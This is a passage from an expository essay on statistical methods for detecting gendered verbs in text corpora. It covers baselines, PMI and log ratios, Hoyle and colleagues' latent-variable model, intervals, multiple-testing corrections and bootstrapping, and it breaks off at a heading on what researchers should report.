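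Most of the imbalance comes from "man" and "woman". Without this pair, the totals are 22.8 million and 18.7 million, or about 1.2 to 1. Some of the imbalance is therefore probably due to the use of "man" for humankind rather than to more writing about male people.

The missing information is easy to restore, since it is the same for every verb:

ln (a/c) = log ratio + ln (all female pairs ÷ all male pairs)

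In the invented text, the last term is ln 0.5, or −0.69. For "giggle", 1.79 − 0.69 = 1.10, which is ln(60/20). For "say", −0.10 − 0.69 = −0.79, which is ln(5,000/11,000). If researchers publish the −0.69 alongside the ranked lists, readers can see both kinds of imbalance.

Using raw counts amounts to assuming a 50-50 baseline, which can reverse the direction of a result. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, give an example from a set of photographs in which men make up 56 per cent of the people pictured with ovens. An earlier measure with a 50-50 baseline therefore treated ovens as associated with men. But the set has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men make up about 71 per cent of the people in it and appear with ovens less often than chance would predict. Although most of the people pictured with ovens are men, a picture of a woman is more likely to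 include an oven than a picture of a man.

### The pooled text and the other gender as baselines

With two genders, using the pooled text or the other gender as the baseline makes little difference to the ranking. The choice matters more when the pool also includes subjects that are neither male nor female, such as companies, dogs and storms. Suppose the invented text has another 700,000 pairs of this kind, none of them with "giggle". The PMI of "giggle" is then 2.01 with women and 0.22 with men. Giggling is now typical of men as well, because they are being compared with all subjects, and only people giggle. The difference between the two values is still 1.79. The wider baseline suits research on what writers say about women in general, while comparing women directly with men shows how the two differ.

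The pooled-text baseline is also easier to extend beyond two genders, since each group can have its own PMI. Aka and colleagues suggest comparing groups directly by subtracting the average score of all the other groups from one group's score.

With either baseline, the scores of different verbs depend on one another, because the rates for each gender must add up to 100 per cent. If a writer added 20,000 sentences about women getting married to the invented text, "say" would fall from 5 per cent of the pairs with women to 4.2 per cent. Its log ratio would move from −0.10 to −0.28, although women in the text speak as often as before. A verb can therefore lean towards men because the text describes women doing something else more often.

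### People in the same occupation

Some verbs go with men because they go with jobs that men hold. Suppose that 40,000 of the male pairs in the invented text are about army officers, but only 2,000 of the female pairs are. If "command" makes up 5 per cent of the pairs for officers of either gender and never occurs with anyone else, its rate is 1 per cent for men and 0.1 per cent for women. The log ratio is −2.30, one of the largest deviations in the text, but it is zero when only officers are counted.

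In *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, Sun and Peng (2021) compared women and men within the same occupation. They collected Wikipedia pages about celebrities in eight occupations, including acting and cooking, and used software to find words for events, such as "marry" and "election". For each comparison, they took equal numbers of women and men from one occupation and separated the career sections from those on personal life. They then ranked the events by odds ratio, dividing the odds for men by the odds for women, so a high score meant an event was more typical of men. Even with occupation held constant, events such as weddings appeared more often in women's career sections than in men's.

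The precaution was necessary because, in their data, 193 of the artists with a career section were women and 30 were men. A comparison across all occupations could have classed "paint" and "exhibit" as female simply because the collection had so many female artists. The drawback of balancing the numbers is that it leaves at most 30 artists of each gender.

In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) instead matched each page about a woman with the page about a man that had the most similar Wikipedia categories, giving more weight to rare categories than to common ones such as "Living people". An American actress might be paired with an American actor. They did this because earlier comparisons had found words like "footballer" and "league" to be the most typical of men's pages. They point out that this is because there are more male footballers,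 both in society and on Wikipedia, not because editors leave out women's football careers.

Comparing similar people is the best way to find out whether writers treat men and women differently when their circumstances are alike. It can't show whether women get to be footballers or officers, and Field and colleagues acknowledge that the gender imbalance in such roles deserves separate study. The comparison also leaves out people without a good match, whose lives may differ most by gender.

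For most books, a researcher has no list of the characters' occupations. The closest substitute is to compare nouns that name the same role, such as "waiter" with "waitress" or "king" with "queen". This works only for the few roles that have separate male and female words. It also assumes that the paired roles are alike, but a queen may be a ruler or a ruler's wife.

### Real-world rates

Researchers can also compare a text with the world it describes. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, distinguish a normative standard, how things ought to be, from a descriptive one, how they are. They applied both to how ten language models linked occupations with gender, using official employment figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, a model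 that links nursing equally with women and men meets a normative standard of parity but not the descriptive standard.

The gender skew of occupation words in text follows employment to some extent. In *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, the log ratios of occupation words in Wikipedia correlated at 0.69 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. Jobs with more women tend to have higher scores, but the correlation doesn't show that the skew in the text is the same size as the skew in employment.

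Another possible baseline is what people believe about the world, which can differ from the facts. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) examined which occupations language models of the time chose for men and women, and compared these choices with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job was. The choices were closer to the ratings. Such ratings are a suitable baseline for measuring whether a model reflects stereotypes, while official statistics suit questions about its accuracy.

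Real-world rates for men and women are available for only a few actions, such as marrying, giving birth or committing murder. There are no official statistics for most verbs, such as "giggle".

### Why zero deviation is not the same as fairness

A score of zero means only that a verb occurs at the same rate with a gender as with the chosen baseline. "Command", for example, scores zero against one baseline and −2.30 against another. Zero may not even be the typical score. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) found that the difference between PMI values leaned slightly towards men for words of every frequency.

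For some verbs, equal rates for male and female subjects would be inaccurate. Men commit most murders, so a newspaper that used "murder" at the same rate with both would misrepresent crime. For other verbs, equal rates might be accurate but miss a difference in the writers' attitudes, for instance if they mention women's giggling with contempt and men's with affection.

A score of zero can be far from even-handed treatment. Suppose the invented text reports 1,000 weddings between a man and a woman and describes each one twice, once with the bride as the subject of "marry" and once with the groom. The rate for "marry" is then 1 per cent with women and 0.5 per cent with men, because the text has half as many pairs about women. Its log ratio is therefore 0.69, and it counts as a female verb. The score would be zero only if the writer mentioned the groom marrying twice as often as the bride.

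## The statistical model that ranks verbs by gender and sentiment

PMI uses only a verb's counts with each gender. It treats "king" and "father" alike, gives "strut", which occurs four times, the same score as "giggle", which occurs 80 times, and doesn't separate flattering verbs from unflattering ones. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle and colleagues addressed all three problems by fitting one statistical model to all the counts at once, with separate runs for the subject pairs and the object pairs.

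The model splits the probability of a pair into three factors:

p(verb, noun, sentiment) = p(verb | sentiment, noun) × p(sentiment | noun) × p(noun)

The upright bar means "given". From right to left, the factors are how common the noun is, how often it goes with verbs of each sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), and how likely each verb is given the noun and the sentiment. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the observed counts most probable.

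### A background plus deviations

The factor for the verb comes from SAGE (sparse additive generative model), an earlier model of text. *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text* (Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing, 2011) proposed it for sorting documents and finding their topics. Older models gave each topic its own full list of word probabilities, so they had to relearn for every topic that "the" is common. SAGE has one background list for all topics and records only how far each topic deviates from it, on a logarithmic scale. These deviations can be added together. For a right-wing blog post about the climate, the model adds one deviation for the topic and another for the political view to the background.

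Hoyle and colleagues replaced topics with features of the noun. The model represents each noun as a row of zeros and ones, with one place for each of the 23 lemmas, two genders and two numbers. "Stewardesses" has a 1 for "steward", for female and for plural, and a 0 in the other 24 places. It shares one feature with "steward" (the lemma) and two with "queens" (female and plural). The central formula is:

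p(verb | sentiment, noun) ∝ exp( m + η_lemma + η_gender + η_number )

Here m is the background, the logarithm of how common the verb is overall. Each η (eta) is the deviation of that verb, in that sentiment, for one feature of the noun. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results are divided by their total to make the probabilities of all verbs add up to 1. With 27 features and three sentiments, each verb has 81 deviations.

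If "serve" has a deviation of 1.5 for the lemma "steward", 0.2 for female, and zero for male and for plural, then before the division the formula makes "serve" 5.5 times as likely with "stewardesses" as in the background (exp(1.5 + 0.2)), 4.5 times as likely with "stewards" and 1.2 times as likely with "queens". Most of the association between stewardesses and serving therefore counts towards the job, and only the 0.2 counts towards the ranking for women.

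The lemma deviation can't account for a verb that goes with only one noun of a pair, as "burn" probably does with "witch". SAGE also allows an extra deviation for each combination of features, but Hoyle and colleagues did not use these. Eisenstein and colleagues used them for combinations of topic and ideology when they predicted the politics of blogs, and in pilot experiments accuracy fell substantially without them. A separate deviation for "witch" could account for "burn" and leave the female deviation for verbs that many female nouns share.

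The single background is also a simplification. *Sparse Additive Text Models with Low Rank Background*, a 2013 follow-up to SAGE, argues that the assumption of one background for every class of text may be too strong. The verb model uses the same background for gods, waiters and aunts, so the lemma deviations have to account for the differences between them.

### The penalty on small deviations

With 81 deviations per verb, a model could fit every chance variation in the counts. To prevent this, Hoyle and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which equals a weight, α, times the sum of the absolute values of all the deviations. The penalty sets many deviations to exactly zero but still allows a few large ones, because a deviation stays nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

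The invented text from the previous section shows how the penalty affects rare verbs. "Giggle" has 60 female subjects, 33.3 more than its baseline, which is about 0.00011 of all 300,000 pairs. "Strut" has three female subjects, 1.7 more than its baseline, or about 0.000006 of all pairs. In a version of the model with gender as the only feature, a verb has a nonzero deviation for women roughly when its excess over the baseline, as a share of all pairs, is larger than α. At α = 0.00001, the deviation is nonzero for "giggle" and zero for "strut", although their log ratios are identical. At α = 0.001, both deviations are zero.

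Dropping weak evidence worked well in SAGE's original tests. When Eisenstein and colleagues sorted newsgroup posts into 20 categories, SAGE was more accurate than the standard model in every experiment, by more than 10 percentage points when training data were scarce. With all the training data, about 90 per cent of SAGE's deviations were zero, and with the least data, more than 98 per cent were. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) reuses the verb model and gives another reason for a penalty, which is that PMI values computed directly from counts tend to be too high.

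Stańczak and colleagues also correct what is probably a misprint in the 2019 paper. Its formula adds the penalties to a measure of fit that should be as large as possible, which would reward large deviations. Their paper instead adds the penalties to a measure of misfit that should be as small as possible.

### A hidden sentiment and an outside lexicon

The counts don't record whether a verb is positive or negative. The model therefore treats sentiment as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes, and adds up the three possibilities:

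p(verb, noun) = p(verb, noun, positive) + p(verb, noun, negative) + p(verb, noun, neutral)

On its own, this would sort the pairs into three groups that might have nothing to do with sentiment, such as court life, family life and war. Hoyle and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, with weight β, which grows as the model's sentiment probabilities for a verb move away from those in a sentiment lexicon, a dictionary that rates words as positive, negative or neutral. The penalty measures this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

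The same team built the lexicon by merging six existing lexica that used incompatible scales (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019, *Combining Sentiment Lexica with a Multi-View Variational Autoencoder*). Three of them labelled words as positive or negative, while another recorded ten people's ratings on a nine-point scale. In the merged lexicon, each word starts with one point each for positive, negative and neutral. Each lexicon that lists the word then adds one point, which a small neural network divides among the three sentiments. A word that all six lexica rate as clearly positive ends up with close to 7 positive points out of 9, or about 78 per cent. A word in only one lexicon can get at most 2 positive points out of 4, or 50 per cent.

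The merged lexicon classified whole texts, such as film reviews and tweets, more accurately than any single lexicon in eight of nine tests. Using the six sets of ratings side by side was more accurate than merging them in five of the nine. *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019) applied the same technique to eight lexica of emotions and also found that merging did not beat using them side by side. The verb model needs a single three-way distribution for each word, so it could not have used unmerged ratings. But accuracy on whole texts is weak evidence of accuracy on single verbs, because errors on individual words partly cancel out in a review but not in a ranked list.

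Some of the source lexica come from newswire, product reviews and social media, whereas the books go back to 1520. The lexicon also rates words without regard to context. "Fan" is among the positive verbs with women as subject, perhaps because its rating reflects the noun meaning "enthusiast", while the books use the verb for women cooling themselves.

"Escort" and "fertilize" are among the top 25 verbs with women as the object in all three sentiment lists. "Escort" has values of 1.2 in the positive list, 1.3 in the negative and 1.4 in the neutral, and "fertilize" has 1.8, 1.6 and 1.6. They probably appear in all three lists because the lexicon has no clear rating for either verb, so the model divides each verb's occurrences among the three sentiments. Since both verbs go mostly with women, the model has to assign them a female deviation in each sentiment.

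Verbs often appear in more than one sentiment list. The positive, negative and neutral lists for women as object have 75 entries but only 59 different verbs, and 14 of the 25 neutral verbs are also in the positive or negative list. "Marry" and "strut" are both positive and neutral, while "burn" and "shame" are both negative and neutral. Treating each entry as separate evidence would count the repeated verbs two or three times.

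### No negative deviations

Hoyle and colleagues also required every deviation to be zero or more. Otherwise a negative deviation for "pregnant" in the negative sentiment could cancel out a positive one in the positive sentiment, and neither number would mean much by itself. They report that their results are largely the same without this rule.

Under this rule, the model can't lower a verb's probability directly. It can only raise the scores of other verbs, and dividing the scores so that the probabilities add up to 1 then lowers the rest. A verb with a deviation of zero is therefore less common with that noun than in the background whenever the model has raised other verbs.

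### The score and its relation to PMI

The score for a verb with women in the positive sentiment is:

τ(verb) ∝ exp( η_female(verb, positive) )

τ leaves out the background and the deviations for lemma and number. The exponential function preserves order, so ranking verbs by τ is the same as ranking them by the female deviation.

The deviation depends on the two penalty weights, and neither has an obviously right value. Hoyle and colleagues used five values of α, from 0 to 0.01, and eight of β, from 0.00001 to 100, and averaged the results over all 40 combinations. This stopped them from picking the combination with the most striking lists, but it mixes results from very different models. At the smallest β, the lexicon barely constrains the three groups. At the largest α, by the arithmetic above, a verb would need an excess of about 410,000 of the 41 million subject pairs to keep a deviation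 for gender, and only very common verbs could reach that.

In a much simpler version, the ranking is identical to the one PMI gives. The proof takes three steps.

1. Remove the sentiments and the penalties, and keep gender as the only feature. Each verb then has one deviation for women and one for men, enough to reproduce the observed rates exactly. With Z for the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the rate of a verb with women is exp(m + η_female) ÷ Z.

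2. PMI is the logarithm of this rate divided by the verb's rate in the pooled text. If the background equals the observed frequencies, the pooled rate is exp(m), and m drops out:

PMI with women = ln [ exp(m + η_female) ÷ Z ÷ exp(m) ] = η_female − ln Z

3. Z is the same for every verb with women, so subtracting ln Z lowers all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged.

The formal statement of the result omits the condition on the background, but the proof relies on it. If every verb had the same background, the deviations would have to reproduce the verbs' full frequencies, and "say", which makes up 5 per cent of the pairs with women, would rank far above "giggle", which makes up 0.06 per cent. The result also doesn't extend to the model behind the published lists, which has penalties, sentiments and two more kinds of feature. It shows that PMI is the starting point for those additions.

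Comparing deviations between genders is risky because each gender has its own constant ln Z. In the invented text, "giggle" has a PMI of −0.98 with men. Its deviation can't be negative, so an exact fit requires a ln Z of at least 0.98 for men. This gives "say" a deviation of at least 1.0 with men, although its PMI is only 0.03. For women, the lowest PMI among the three example verbs is −0.06. If no other verb is lower, the deviation of "giggle" with women can be as low as about 0.9, which is less than that of "say" with men, although "giggle" is by far the more gendered verb. A penalty discourages large deviations but doesn't make the two constants equal. In the published object lists, the values reach 3.4 for women and 2.7 for men, but this difference alone doesn't show that writers treat women more distinctively.

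### Reading the printed values

The published lists give a number beside each verb in columns headed τ. Many of these numbers are below 1, including 0.4 for "go" and 0.1 for "find" among the neutral verbs with women as subject. The simplest explanation is that they are the deviations themselves, averaged over the 40 settings. The deviations can't be negative, so their exponentials would all be at least 1 unless the researchers had rescaled them, which the sign ∝ would allow.

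Later work supports this reading. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Stańczak and colleagues, puts the same τ headings above values as low as 0.6 and describes the ranking as by "largest average deviation". On this reading, the 2.3 beside "marry" with women as its object corresponds to a factor of about 10 before the division by Z, but this doesn't mean that "marry" is ten times as common with women as with men.

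The order of the verbs is harder to explain. The positive verbs with women as object begin with "marry" at 2.3, "assure" at 3.4, "escort" at 1.2 and "exclaim" at 1.0, so the column isn't sorted by the printed values. The order isn't random either, because the values fall in runs. For positive verbs with men as subject, they fall from 1.6 to 1.3, then from 1.7 to 1.2, from 1.9 to 1.3 and from 1.7 to 1.3. The other columns have similar runs.

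Runs like these would appear if the researchers had sorted first by an unprinted whole number and used the deviation only to break ties. That number might be how many of the 40 settings placed the verb near the top. This would also explain why "go" and "find" made the list with such small values, because very common verbs are among the few that can keep a deviation under the heaviest penalties. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* explains neither the values nor their order, so this is a guess from the pattern. Checking the sorting code would test it, and the ACL Anthology lists a software archive with the published paper.

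"Fight", "fail" and "fake" are among the top 25 negative verbs for both male and female subjects. PMI could not produce this, because with only two genders a verb above its baseline with one must be below it with the other. A probable cause is that the formula has no deviation for sentiment alone. "Fight" makes up a larger share of negative verbs than of all verbs, whatever the subject's gender, and the model can represent this only in the deviations for lemma, gender or number. Part of a verb's score for women may therefore reflect how negative the verb is. Subtracting the male deviation from the female one, within each sentiment, would remove the part that the two genders share. For "fight", with 1.2 for men and 0.4 for women, the difference would indicate a stronger association with men, subject to the uncertainty about the constants.

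## How large and how certain a deviation must be

Researchers have not agreed on how far a verb must depart from its baseline to count as gendered. Some keep a fixed number of verbs, some set a minimum count, and others use a significance test. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared ways of finding the words that distinguish one group of speakers from another. They acknowledge that one of the two methods they recommend gives no clear cut-off between words that matter and words that don't. Size and certainty need separate cut-offs, because a large deviation can be due to chance and a reliable one can be too small to matter.

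### Lists of a fixed length

A fixed-length list, such as the top 25 and top 200 that Hoyle and colleagues used, is always full, whatever the text contains. If someone assigned "he" and "she" at random to every sentence in the text, a top-25 list for each gender would still contain 25 female verbs and 25 male ones.

Hoyle and colleagues' list of neutral verbs with women as subject has too few strong candidates, so it also includes weak ones. "Spin" and "sniff" have values of 1.6, but "find", "fall", "fell" and "extend" have values of only 0.1. If these numbers are deviations, as seems likely, 1.6 makes a verb's weight about five times as large and 0.1 raises it by about 10 per cent. "Extend" is also the first verb on the neutral list for men, at 0.7, so the women's list alone would give a reader the wrong impression of it.

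### An interval for each verb

Valentini and colleagues give each log ratio a margin of error. For all but the most common verbs, it depends almost entirely on the verb's count with women, a, and its count with men, c:

standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/c)

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log ratio. For "giggle" in the invented text, the standard error is √(1/60 + 1/20), or 0.26, so the interval is 1.79 ± 0.51.

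| Verb | With women | With men | Log ratio | 95% interval | Interval as a ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giggle | 60 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.29 to 2.30 | 3.6 to 10 |
| strut | 3 | 1 | 1.79 | −0.47 to 4.06 | 0.6 to 58 |
| say | 5,000 | 11,000 | −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.06 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

"Giggle" clearly leans towards women, and by a lot. "Strut" has the same log ratio, but its interval includes zero, so it could lean either way. "Say" almost certainly leans towards men, but its rate is only 6 to 14 per cent higher with men than with women.

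With enough text, nearly every common verb will, like "say", show a difference that is statistically significant even if it is small. For a verb that makes up 1 per cent of 41 million subject pairs, a relative difference of less than 1 per cent between the two rates is enough for significance. A significance test alone therefore excludes few common verbs in a corpus of that size. One simple remedy is to drop verbs whose intervals include zero and rank the rest by the end of the interval closer to zero. "Giggle" then scores 1.29, "say" scores 0.06, and "strut" is dropped.

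In small samples, even a large difference can be due to chance. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* does not account for this when it ranks words by the raw difference between two counts and lists the ten most characteristic. If a word occurs 20 times in the text for women and 30 times in the text for men, and the two sets of text are equally long, its log ratio is −0.41, with an interval from −0.97 to 0.16. The interval includes 0, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

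### Why rare verbs crowd the top

Suppose gender makes no difference to a verb that occurs four times in the invented text, where a third of all pairs have a female subject. The chance that at least three of the four have a female subject is 1 in 9. Among 900 such verbs, about 100 would score at least as high as "strut" by chance, and about 11 of these would have only female subjects and so an infinite log ratio. A verb that occurs 80 times would almost never have 60 female subjects by chance, since the expected number is 27. Large texts contain many rare verbs, so a ranking by PMI or log ratio tends to begin with rare verbs that score high by chance.

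In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) found that many of their top-ranked words were unreliable. They studied 570,000 sentence pairs, each made by showing a crowdworker a photo's caption and asking for a new sentence that was definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the photo. For captions containing a noun such as "man", they ranked the words in the new sentences by PMI and tested the top ones for significance. The top five for "man" were "rock-climbing", "videoing", "armband", "tatooes" and "gent", and none was significant. Across the ten gendered nouns in their main table, 27 of the 50 top-ranked words were not significant even at 0.01, the looser of the two levels they used.

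Monroe and colleagues use US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000 as an example. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which fits how the two parties argued. But the ratio for "April" was higher, at 7.4.

### Minimum counts and zeros

A minimum count removes the rarest verbs, but researchers set it at very different levels. Rudinger and colleagues left out any pair of words that occurred together fewer than five times. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which applied a similar analysis to sentences written by language models, required only three. Valentini and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than 100 times in total. In the invented text, "strut" and "giggle" tie at the top of the list for women with a minimum of three. A minimum of five removes "strut", and a minimum total of 100 also removes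 "giggle".

Monroe and colleagues argue that a minimum count removes the worst cases but does not solve the problem, because the rarest remaining words move to the top. They cite Levitt and Dubner's (2005) list of the baby names most typical of highly educated parents, which included only names that occurred at least ten times. They suspect that the top names, such as "Lucienne" and "Dov", occurred barely more often than that. A minimum still helps, because a verb with ten occurrences in the invented text has about a 1 in 300 chance of matching the score of "strut" by luck, compared with 1 in 9 for a verb with four.

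Adding a small number to each count avoids infinite scores but doesn't make the scores reliable. If "strut" had no male subjects, adding 0.5 to each count would give it a log ratio of 2.64, with an interval of −0.32 to 5.60. Because that interval includes zero, there would be no good evidence that the verb leans towards women.

*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), a study of targeted messages that language models wrote for different groups, adds 1 to each count. In its worked example, "driven" appears 25 times out of 500 in text for men and 10 times out of 600 in text for women. The paper gives the odds ratio as about 2.47, but its formula produces 2.93. The interval around 2.93 is about 1.4 to 6, so the size of the difference is very uncertain even with 35 occurrences.

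### Scores that allow for uncertainty

Monroe and colleagues keep rare words but divide each word's log odds ratio by its standard error. The resulting z-score is the number of standard errors between the log odds ratio and zero. Doing the same with the log ratios from the invented text gives z-scores of 6.9 for "giggle", 1.6 for "strut" and −5.6 for "say". The customary cut-off of 1.96 excludes "strut". In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error moved words about women and their right to choose to the top of the Democratic list, and words about babies and children to the top of the Republican one.

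However, a common word gets a z-score further from zero than a rare word with the same lean. If "giggle" had 15 female subjects and 5 male ones, its rate would still be six times as high with women, but its z-score would be only 3.5, closer to zero than the −5.6 of "say". Herdağdelen and Baroni also ranked actions by z-score, so a very common phrase needed only a slight lean to rank high. This may be why ordinary phrases such as "take part" and "provide information" reached their feminine top ten. A rare action can't score far from zero, so a z-score near zero doesn't show that an action is neutral.

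Monroe and colleagues' first recommended method adds a prior, which works like an imaginary sample in which both groups use every word equally often. For verbs, with α₀ imaginary pairs for each gender, of which α contain the verb, the log ratio becomes:

ln [ (a + α)/(all female pairs + α₀) ÷ (c + α)/(all male pairs + α₀) ]

If the prior consists of 10,000 imaginary pairs with the same verb frequencies as the invented text, α is 2.7 for "giggle" and 0.13 for "strut". The ratio of rates falls from 6 to 5.3 for both verbs, so only dividing by the standard error separates them.

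A prior from other text can affect each word differently. Monroe and colleagues based theirs on Senate speeches on all topics. "The" is common everywhere, so it got a large imaginary count, while "infant" is rare outside the abortion debate and got a small one. As a result, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" left the Republican top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

The size of the prior also matters. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) applied this score to stories that language models wrote about caste and religion, and set the prior to the full word counts of all the stories combined. A prior as large as the whole invented text would reduce the ratio for "giggle" from 6 to 1.75. Published scores of this kind are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers report the prior.

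The second recommended method uses the same kind of penalty as Hoyle and colleagues' model to shrink most differences to exactly zero. For Senate speeches congratulating sports teams, where one would expect no party difference, it left only a few words, and their differences were very small. The resulting list can be almost empty, unlike a list of fixed length. The researcher still has to choose the weight of the penalty, and a heavier weight leaves fewer words.

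### Testing thousands of verbs

If a researcher tests 5,000 verbs at the 0.05 level and none of them is gendered, about 250 will still test as significant. If these false positives split evenly, 125 verbs will be wrongly linked to each gender, five times as many as needed to fill a list of 25.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 5,000 verbs and a level of 5 per cent, each verb needs a p-value below 0.00001, or a z-score beyond about 4.4 in either direction. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less, but misses many real differences. "Giggle" and "say" both pass, so the correction doesn't remove trivial differences. Rudinger and colleagues used Holm's version, which is slightly less strict because it raises the p-value threshold after each significant result.

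The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Valentini and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/5,000, the second with 0.05 × 2/5,000, and so on. The last p-value that is no larger than its threshold marks the cutoff, and all verbs up to and including that one pass. If the cutoff falls at the 400th p-value, where the threshold is 0.004, then 400 verbs pass and at most about 20 of them should be false alarms. This correction suits a long list of verbs for further study, while Bonferroni is better for a claim about one particular verb.

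Either correction depends on which tests the researcher counts. Hoyle and colleagues compared the shares of positive, negative and neutral words applied to men and women, separately for adjectives, verbs with the gendered noun as subject, and verbs with it as object. That makes nine comparisons, but they divided 0.05 by three, for a significance threshold of 0.017. Dividing by nine would have given 0.006.

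### What a permutation test shuffles

A permutation test shuffles labels many times and records how often the shuffled labels give a result at least as large as the real one. The interpretation of that frequency depends on what the labels are attached to.

Hoyle and colleagues used an unpaired permutation test on their two lists of 200 verbs. Such a test usually involves pooling the lists, dividing the 400 verbs at random into two groups of 200, and comparing the groups, for instance by their share of verbs about the body. It tests whether the lists differ in the kinds of verb they contain, not whether any single verb is associated with one gender. It also doesn't account for verbs that are on the lists by chance.

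Valentini and colleagues measured how strongly a set of occupations were each associated in Wikipedia with eight male words, such as "he" and "son", and eight female ones. To test a score based on word embeddings, they repeatedly divided the 16 words at random into two new groups and recalculated the score. Only the two occupations with the strongest female association were significant. For the PMI difference, they used the standard error instead, and most occupations were significant. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in both cases.

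They conclude that shuffling has too little power when the word lists are short. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two tests also measure different kinds of uncertainty. The standard error treats the 16 words as fixed and accounts only for chance variation in how often they occur with an occupation. Shuffling the words tests whether the association is consistent across the words in each group, which matters if the claim is about women in general rather than eight particular words.

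A similar test could check verbs like "burn", which may be on Hoyle and colleagues' list only because of "witch". A researcher could swap the gender labels within randomly chosen noun pairs, so that "witch" sometimes counts as male and "wizard" as female. If the whole deviation comes from that pair, swapping its labels mostly reverses the direction of the deviation and leaves its size about the same, so the result is not significant. The result would be significant for a verb that deviates in the same direction across many pairs.

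### When one book repeats a phrase

The intervals above are calculated as if each occurrence were independent, like a new coin toss. Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, call this the bag-of-words model. It assumes that a word is equally likely at every point in the text, but in real books the occurrences of a word tend to cluster.

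Suppose 40 of the 60 female subjects of "giggle" come from one children's book with the refrain "the girls giggled". Without that book, "giggle" has 20 female subjects and 20 male ones, and its log ratio falls from 1.79 to 0.69, far below the interval of 1.29 to 2.30. The interval is too narrow because it treats 40 repetitions by one writer as 40 independent pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one.

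In Rudinger and colleagues' results, the misspelling "wemon" is among the top five words for "women" and is significant at the 0.001 level. A few crowdworkers who always misspelled the word may have produced this result.

Koplenig, in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, concludes that classical significance tests are unsuitable for corpora because the words are not a random sample. *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests* urges researchers to stop using these two tests, the most familiar ones, to compare vocabularies. It lists several earlier papers that criticised them, including *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016). Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, offers a test that assumes nothing about how words are distributed within or across documents and also works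 for the log ratio.

Mildenberger's test compares two separate corpora, whereas men and women appear in the same books. For verb counts, a researcher can instead use a bootstrap, which resamples whole books:

1. Draw as many books as the corpus contains, at random, allowing the same book more than once.
2. Recount the verb and recalculate its log ratio.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

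In the example, the children's book would be missing from some samples and appear twice or more in others, so the interval for "giggle" would be much wider. The dataset that Hoyle and colleagues used has counts for each year but not for each book, so its users could resample years but couldn't identify a single repetitive book.

### A test of the whole table

Another option is to test all the verbs together. Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, did this for grammatical gender, such as the feminine gender of *Brücke*, the German word for "bridge". They used Wikipedia in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and measured the mutual information between a noun's gender and the verbs it goes with:

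mutual information = Σ p(gender, verb) × log₂ [ p(gender, verb) ÷ ( p(gender) × p(verb) ) ]

The logarithm is the PMI of one gender and one verb, so mutual information is the average PMI over the table, weighted by how often each combination occurs. It is zero if male and female nouns occur with each verb at the same rate.

They kept only the most frequent verbs, enough to cover 90 per cent of all verb occurrences, and filtered the nouns in the same way, partly to exclude the lemmatizer's mistakes, which they expected to be rare words. They then shuffled the genders of the nouns 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher mutual information than the real table. Comparing the table with shuffled versions is better than comparing its mutual information with zero, because rare verbs produce some mutual information by chance even if there is no real relationship.

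As controls, they repeated the test with grammatical case and number (singular or plural) in place of the verbs. They expected no relationship with gender and found none. In all six languages, gender was significantly related to the verbs that had the noun as subject or direct object.

The effects were small. In Spanish, the mutual information between a noun's gender and its verb was 0.009 bits for both subjects and objects. The maximum for two genders is 1 bit, so knowing the verb removes about 1 per cent of the uncertainty about the noun's gender. Effects were generally larger for nouns that refer to people and animals. Williams and colleagues write that they don't know whether the relationships reflect gender stereotypes, or whether gender causes writers to choose particular words.

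A noun's meaning could also explain a relationship between its grammatical gender and the verbs used with it. If many words for food happen to be feminine, "eat" will go with feminine nouns even if gender has no influence on writers. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) examined this for adjectives in five languages. It estimated the mutual information between gender and adjectives at 0.24 to 0.55 bits before controlling for the noun's meaning and below 0.001 bits afterwards. The lower values still differed significantly from those of models trained on shuffled genders, but the paper concludes that gender has no meaningful effect on the choice of adjective.

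### What to report

A reader can judge a gendered verb only if the researcher reports:

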